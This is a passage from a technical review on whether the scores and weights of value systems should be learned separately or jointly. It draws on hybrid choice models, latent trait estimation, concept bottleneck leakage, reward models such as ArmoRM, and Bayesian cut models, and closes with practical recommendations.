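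The method with stored comparisons had only 100 training comparisons per agent for each question. Its weaker results could therefore be due to too little data as much as to the lack of queries about the policy's own behaviour. Giving it the same number of extra comparisons, taken from ordinary trajectories, would separate the two explanations. PbMORL is a fairer baseline in this respect, since its settings imply about 1.5 million comparisons in Firefighters.

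Simulated agents can answer millions of questions, but real people can't. The researchers acknowledge that practical applications will require fewer queries.

Neither the paper nor its supplement includes a two-stage baseline, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with fixed penalties. The results therefore show that this version of joint learning works better than two other methods in simulation, but not that it does so because it learns the grounding and weights together.

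The closest available comparison is the Firefighters grounding in the group's 2026 article on individual agents. The researchers used exact graded labels to learn that grounding separately, and it agreed with the true grounding on about 99% of pairs, compared with 96.7% for professionalism and 95.1% for proximity here. The two studies used different trajectories and tests, so the gap may not mean much, but it suggests that precise labels can make up for a lack of information from overall choices.

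In Firefighters, the algorithm found four groups in eight runs and five in the other two, which was closer to the true number than the other methods got. In the car environment, it found only four to six groups for 14 value systems. Some of those systems may produce almost the same preferences, so fewer groups can be enough to predict choices. In some Firefighters runs, two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy.

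The researchers knew every agent's true weights in both environments, but they don't report how close the learned weights were to them. High representativeness doesn't mean the learned weights were accurate, because the Roadworld experiments showed that weights can predict at least 95% of an agent's preferences and still be off by more than 0.2.

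## Choosing between separate and joint learning

The experiments with Swiss travellers and simulated societies do not show whether joint learning produces better weights than two-stage learning. Researchers in several other fields use models with the same two parts and have fitted them both jointly and in two stages, sometimes to the same data.

### Attitudes and travel choices

Transport researchers use hybrid choice models to estimate how attitudes affect decisions. An attitude is like a value in that nobody can observe it directly. One part of the model infers it from answers to survey questions, and the other estimates how strongly it influences choices. Sequential estimation fits the survey part first and then holds it fixed, while simultaneous estimation fits both parts together. (The parallel isn't exact, because an attitude belongs to a person, whereas an alignment function scores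 options.)

Bierlaire, Ben-Akiva and Walker (2026), in *Estimating hybrid choice models with Biogeme*, fitted the same model both ways to data on 889 travellers in Switzerland, who had chosen between driving, public transport and slow modes such as walking. The attitude in the model was how car-centric a person is, which the survey measured with nine statements, for example that fuel prices should rise to reduce congestion and air pollution.

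| | Sequential | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the attitude on the appeal of driving | 3.80 | 9.79 |
| Effect of travel time on the appeal of driving | −26.2 | −27.3 |
| Computing time | 27 minutes | 90 minutes |

The effect of travel time hardly changed, but the effect of the attitude more than doubled. A change of units can't explain the increase, because both versions use the same statement about fuel prices to set the attitude's scale, and the estimated spread of attitudes is almost the same in both. Bierlaire and colleagues take the result as an argument for simultaneous estimation.

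However, the sequential version used less information. Its second stage predicts a person's attitude from five background characteristics, such as education and having car-oriented parents, and does not use their answers to the nine statements. According to the published estimates, these characteristics explain no more than about a tenth of the differences in attitude between people, and the model treats the rest as random.

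The log-likelihoods, which are higher when a model makes the data more probable, support this explanation. In the sequential version, the log-likelihood is −13,030 for the survey part and −508 for the choice part, for a total of −13,538. The simultaneous version also has 40 parameters in total, and its log-likelihood is −13,513. The improvement of 25 is large, and it comes from connecting each person's answers with their choices. Two-stage learning of value systems doesn't lose information in this way, because the alignment functions score the same options that the agent chose between.

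The two methods agree much better when the second stage uses each person's answers. *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models* (Vij and Hess, 2025) studied the preferences of about 1,000 workers for working from home. Its model sorts the workers into four classes with different preferences and uses three attitudes to predict each worker's class. The sequential version calculated each worker's attitude scores from that worker's answers and then fitted the choice model. The simultaneous version gave almost identical estimates and did not change the outcome of any statistical test, but it required much more computation.

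Sequential estimation can still give biased results when the attitude scores used in the choice model are imprecise. The difference between a person's predicted and real attitude becomes part of the model's noise, which usually shrinks the estimated effects. Bahamonde-Birke and Ortúzar (2014), in *Is sequential estimation a suitable second best*, found that a correction removes the bias if the variation in this difference is small compared with the choice model's own error, but they can't guarantee good results if it is large.

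Normalization cancels shrinkage that affects all values equally, but normalized weights are ratios of coefficients, which can be unreliable for other reasons. *Sequential and Simultaneous Estimation of Hybrid Discrete Choice Models* (Raveau, Alvarez-Daziano and colleagues, 2010) compared both methods on travel data from Santiago and on synthetic data. Both gave unbiased coefficients, but problems arose in calculating the value of time, which is the ratio of the time coefficient to the cost coefficient.

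### How joint fitting changes what a value means

In *Two-step estimation of latent trait models*, Kuha and Bakk (2023) compared two-step and joint estimation on simulated surveys, with 1,000 datasets for each of 48 settings. The yes-or-no answers reflected two hidden traits, and both methods estimated the effect of one trait on the other. The two-step method first learns how the answers reflect each trait, then holds this relationship fixed while estimating the effect from the answers themselves. With 1,000 respondents per dataset, two-step and joint estimates were about equally accurate.

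Joint estimation did better in some of the settings with the poorest data. One of these had only 200 respondents and four questions per trait. The answers were only loosely related to the traits, and about 80% were "yes". The true effect was 0.63. The root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra influence, was 0.61 for two-step estimation and 0.46 for joint estimation. A few extreme two-step estimates caused most of this gap, and the median errors were closer, at 0.23 and 0.20. Kuha and Bakk suggest that the two traits stabilise each other when they are estimated together.

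They also tried the common shortcut of calculating a score for every person and treating it as exact. With the same kind of questions and 1,000 respondents, the shortcut recovered only about half of the true effect. Two-stage learning takes the same shortcut, so its first stage needs to be accurate.

The main drawback of joint fitting appeared when Kuha and Bakk analysed the answers of 1,374 people in the Netherlands to questions about what matters in a job. Three answers measured intrinsic work values: using initiative, achieving something and having a responsible job. The table shows how strongly "a responsible job" reflects these values, on a scale where "using initiative" counts as 1.

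| Background variables in the model | Two-step | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.563 | 0.589 |
| Gender, age and household | 0.563 | 0.631 |
| All of these, education, class, work status and parents' education | 0.563 | 0.804 |

Each person's answers are the same in every row, but the joint method redefines the value whenever the researchers add variables to explain it, a problem called interpretational confounding. Kuha and Bakk consider the shifts mild in this case because the three answers keep their signs and order of importance.

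A jointly learned grounding would have the same problem. If an engineer added fifty new drivers to the data, the new drivers' choices would alter the alignment functions, and the existing drivers' weights would all change even though none of them had made a new trip. With a fixed grounding, the engineer only has to infer fifty new sets of weights.

When the first stage is fixed, the margins of error for the final estimates need to include its uncertainty. When Kuha and Bakk ignored that uncertainty, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 70% of the time in some settings. More first-stage data can solve this problem. In an analysis of 36 countries, they used data from almost 59,000 people to learn what the answers measure and data from 1,000 to 2,000 people per country to estimate the effects. The first stage then added practically nothing to the uncertainty. Fitting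 all 836 parameters jointly took four and a half hours, while fitting them in two stages took little more than half an hour.

Neither method protects against a wrong assumption about what the questions measure. In another simulation, two questions reflected a second trait that the model left out, like an efficiency rating that also reflects fuel use. Both methods gave biased results, though the bias was noticeably smaller, but still substantial, with two steps.

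### Concept scores that carry hidden information

In machine learning, the closest relative of a grounding with weights is the concept bottleneck model. It predicts named concepts from an input and then predicts a label from the concepts alone. To identify a bird in a photo, for example, it might first predict the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared three ways of training such a model:

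- In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, it learns from the predicted concepts, and the concept predictor stays fixed.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

Models mislabeled 24.0% of bird photos with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training. On knee X-rays, sequential and joint training tied. Joint training therefore does not always improve predictions.

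The paper describes sequential training as the limit of joint training as λ becomes very large. This is true if the concept labels determine the concept scores. But rankings don't determine a grounding's scores, so joint learning still uses overall choices to select among the groundings that fit the rankings, however large λ is.

Later work found that jointly trained models are prone to leakage, the problem suspected in the Swiss train study. Leakage can occur even with concept labels, because scores that match the same label can still differ. For example, comfort scores of 0.95 and 0.75 both match the label "comfortable", but the difference between them could encode which train is cheaper.

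*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) explains why joint training is especially prone to leakage. Joint training can adjust the concept scores to make the label predictor more accurate, so the scores no longer reflect how confident the model is about each concept.

Concept accuracy may not show the difference between separate and joint learning. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022), joint training usually predicts labels better than sequential training, with about as many concept errors, but sequential training learns more robust concepts. Coherence has a similar weakness because it measures the order of the scores but not what the gaps between them contain.

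Learning the concepts first reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) notes that researchers first found leakage in joint training and later in sequential training. In both cases, it arises when the label predictor receives graded scores instead of yes-or-no concepts. Rounding the scores would prevent this, but an alignment function needs graded scores because its weights multiply them. Limiting each network's inputs is more practical. A comfort network that receives only waits and changes can't record the ticket price directly, although its score may still reflect the price if cheap trains tend to have more changes.

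Independent training would mean inferring weights from experts' ratings of the options instead of from learned scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that this approach best preserves the meaning of concepts, but that the model then has to make predictions from scores it wasn't trained on. For example, if the comfort network's scores differed less between options than the experts' ratings did, weights inferred from those ratings would make comfort count for too little in an app that used the scores.

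The 2022 study of robustness also describes a hybrid that trains the concepts first and then continues with joint training. This would be useful for value systems because researchers could save the initial grounding and measure how much the choices change it during joint training.

### Features first in robots and language models

A robot arm that carries cups needs to know which features of a movement matter, such as distance from a laptop, and how much each one matters. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) has people teach the features before the robot learns to combine them. To teach the laptop feature, a person starts with the arm directly above the laptop and guides it away. The algorithm then uses this recording, called a feature trace, as follows:

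1. It assumes that the feature falls steadily along the trace, so a trace with ten positions gives 45 ordered pairs.
2. It treats the starting points of all traces as equal, and likewise the end points.
3. It trains a neural network to respect both kinds of information and rescales the output.

By default, a trace starts at the feature's highest value, 1, and ends at its lowest, 0, but people can state other values if it covers only part of the range. These end points anchor the scale, which ordinary comparisons don't do. The same idea could work for routes. Sorting ten routes from most to least comfortable also gives 45 comparisons, and one very comfortable and one very uncomfortable reference route would set the scale.

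The paper reports that teaching features first required less data and generalised better than learning the whole reward at once from demonstrations. The two methods received different kinds of human input, so some of the benefit may come from the traces rather than the order of learning. For someone who can collect data about one value at a time, though, the combined benefit matters more than its source.

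Some reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones, also learn in stages. ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), has separate scores for 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The researchers first froze an existing language model with 8 billion parameters and fitted one linear layer to numerical ratings. This layer is small enough to train on an ordinary processor. They then trained a second network, the gate, on overall preferences to learn how much weight each objective should have for a given prompt.

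ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a set of tests for reward models, with 97.3 in reasoning and 76.8 in the harder chat category. This shows that a model with named scores can perform well. The scores provide little evidence about the order of training, because the comparison was with other reward models and not with a jointly trained ArmoRM.

The gate's weights also depend on the prompt and not on the user, so two people who ask the same question get the same weights. FaST, which learns weights for each user, is closer to identifying value systems. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) uses ArmoRM to choose between rewrites of private text, partly because ArmoRM is modular. If the gate's general-purpose weights didn't suit that task, a developer could keep the 19 scores and retrain only the gate.

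A reward model with separate scores may also work differently inside. *reward-lens* (2026) looked for the layer at which a reward model has formed half of its final preference between two responses. In Skywork, which has a single score, this happened about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, which has separate scores, it happened earlier on average, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes the variation to ArmoRM's several objectives and its gate, but it compared only one model of each type, so other differences between them could also be responsible. The result also doesn't establish that a score called "helpfulness" measures helpfulness.

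### Passing uncertainty forward but not back

Unlike ordinary two-stage learning, joint learning carries uncertainty about the grounding over to the weights and lets choices change the grounding. A cut model, a method from statistics, does only the first.

The method is Bayesian, so it works with probability distributions over the possible groundings and weights. Let φ stand for the grounding, w for the weights, Z for the one-value comparisons and Y for the choices. In a full Bayesian analysis, the probability of a grounding after seeing all the data is

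p(φ | Y, Z) ∝ p(φ | Z) · p(Y | φ)

The first factor describes what the comparisons say about the grounding. The second is the feedback term, which is larger for groundings that make the choices easier to explain. A cut model leaves out the feedback term and uses

p_cut(φ, w) = p(φ | Z) · p(w | Y, φ)

*Stochastic Approximation Cut Algorithm for Inference in Modularized Bayesian Models* (2020) describes this as letting information flow in only one direction. In practice, a researcher would proceed as follows:

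1. Draw a grounding at random from those that the comparisons support.
2. Infer the distribution of an agent's weights from the choices, using this grounding, and draw one set of weights.
3. Repeat both steps, perhaps 1,000 times, and report the spread of all the weights.

The resampling procedure for finding realistic margins of error works in much the same way. Step 2 has to start afresh for every grounding. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (2022) cites a 2015 warning by the statistician Martyn Plummer that some simpler sampling algorithms may not produce the cut distribution. For linear weights, starting afresh takes little computation, because each repetition is little more than a logistic regression. Obtaining many plausible versions of a large neural network is the computationally demanding part.

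Pharmacologists have long used cut models, with one part describing a drug's concentration in the body and another describing its effect. As *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (2021) explains, they usually expect better estimates of the concentration without feedback from the effects. The body's response to a drug is harder to model, and a mistake in modeling it shouldn't alter the concentration estimated from blood samples. People's choices are likewise harder to model than their answers to a question about comfort.

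### When cutting the feedback helps

Suppose comfort on a train journey depends on waiting time and the number of changes, and the grounding has to establish how many minutes of waiting are as uncomfortable as one change. One-value comparisons give 10 minutes, with a standard error of 2. Travellers' overall choices suggest 20 minutes, with a standard error of 1, because many people also avoid changes for fear of missing a connection. The model has no value for punctuality, so it attributes the effect of this fear to comfort.

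A full Bayesian analysis weights the two estimates by their precision:

(10/2² + 20/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 18

The standard error is 0.9, so the estimate is precise but far from what people mean by comfort. A cut model keeps the estimate at 10 minutes, with a standard error of 2. It will underpredict how strongly travellers avoid changes, and this poor fit is a useful sign that a value is missing.

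If the choice model were correct, the cut would waste information, since the full analysis would have a standard error of 0.9 instead of 2. Even if the choices are biased, the full analysis has a lower average squared error than the cut with these numbers, as long as the choices are off by less than about 2.2 minutes.

*Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) finds the same pattern in general. When the second part of a model is badly wrong, only the cut distribution concentrates on the true value of the first part's parameters as data accumulate. When the second part is only slightly wrong, the full distribution is more precise and gives similar estimates, so it's unclear which to prefer.

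Researchers can also reduce the feedback without removing it, an approach statisticians call semi-modular inference. In the train example, they could treat the choices as if they contained a quarter of the information they do. The two estimates would then have equal weight, and the result would be 15 minutes. Like capping the penalties in joint learning, this is a compromise, and the researcher must decide how much feedback to allow.

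When the cut and full results differ greatly, *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) proposes replacing the suspect part of the model and checking whether the two results then agree. Here, a researcher could add punctuality as a value. If the full analysis's estimate then fell from 18 minutes to about 10, punctuality would be a good explanation for the gap.

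*Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) points out that in a full analysis, a mistake in either part contaminates both. A cut model protects only the grounding, so mistakes in the comparisons and in the choice model still affect the weights.

A cut model also can't fill gaps in the one-value data. In the earlier example with three options, suitable weights existed only if the middling option's two scores added up to less than 1. If all pairs of scores between 0 and 1 are equally plausible beforehand, half of the groundings a cut model draws won't fit the agent's overall ranking under any weights. Constrained joint learning would reject these groundings.

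### A practical choice

The choice depends first on whether anyone will read the weights. A company that only wants to predict ticket sales can use free joint learning, in which nothing preserves the meaning of the scores, or a plain reward model without values. It should judge the model by its predictions for travellers outside the training data, and it shouldn't present the weights as a description of what people care about.

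If the weights must be readable, the choice between separate and joint learning depends mainly on the one-value data and on how reliable the linear model of choice is.

| One-value data | Linear model is credible | Linear model is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Many accurate judgements of amounts | Two-stage | Two-stage |
| Few or noisy judgements of amounts | Full Bayesian joint learning | Cut model |
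| Accurate rankings without amounts | Constrained joint learning | Collect amounts, or use a cut model and report wide ranges |

When there are many accurate judgements of how much each value is promoted, the choices add little to the grounding. Two-stage learning is then the simplest method and the easiest to check. It also lets engineers add new users without changing anyone else's weights.

When such judgements are scarce or noisy, the choices can help, provided the model interprets them correctly. A full Bayesian analysis lets each source of data influence the result according to its precision. Constrained joint learning is less suitable because it has to satisfy every one-value comparison, even the mistaken ones. If the linear model may be wrong, a cut model at least shows how uncertain the weights are.

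The case for constrained joint learning is strongest when the available rankings are accurate but don't include amounts, because the method can infer the sizes of the differences from choices. To do this, however, it assumes that values combine linearly. Suppose a driver refuses every trip that uses more than five litres of fuel. Joint learning can imitate this rule by giving all trips above five litres extremely low sustainability scores. The ranking of trips by fuel use stays correct, so coherence stays at 100%, but the scores now include one driver's personal rule. Other drivers who share the grounding would then also have extremely low sustainability scores for trips that use slightly more than five litres.

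An engineer can fix the measures of some values and learn the rest. A navigation app can measure travel time and fuel use directly, so the engineer doesn't need to learn them from rankings or adjust them to fit choices. Only comfort needs a learned score. Fixing the other two also prevents joint learning from distorting their grounding.

The credibility of the linear model is something researchers can test. They can set aside some one-value comparisons and all the choices of some agents, learn a grounding in two stages, and then continue with joint training from there. For the agents they set aside, they infer weights from half of the choices and predict the other half. The results suggest what to do next:

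- If joint training predicts the new agents' choices better, reproduces the held-out comparisons equally well and barely changes the weights, either grounding will do, and the joint one predicts slightly better.
- If it predicts better but reproduces fewer of the comparisons, the scores are probably absorbing something the values don't cover. Adding a value or a feature is a better remedy than accepting the new scores.
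- If predictions improve and the comparisons hold up but the weights change a lot, the one-value data don't fix the sizes of the differences. Ratings against reference options, or a few trade-off questions, would show which weights are closer to the truth.
- If joint training improves the fit only for agents in the training data, it has memorised their choices, and the two-stage grounding is the safer one to keep.
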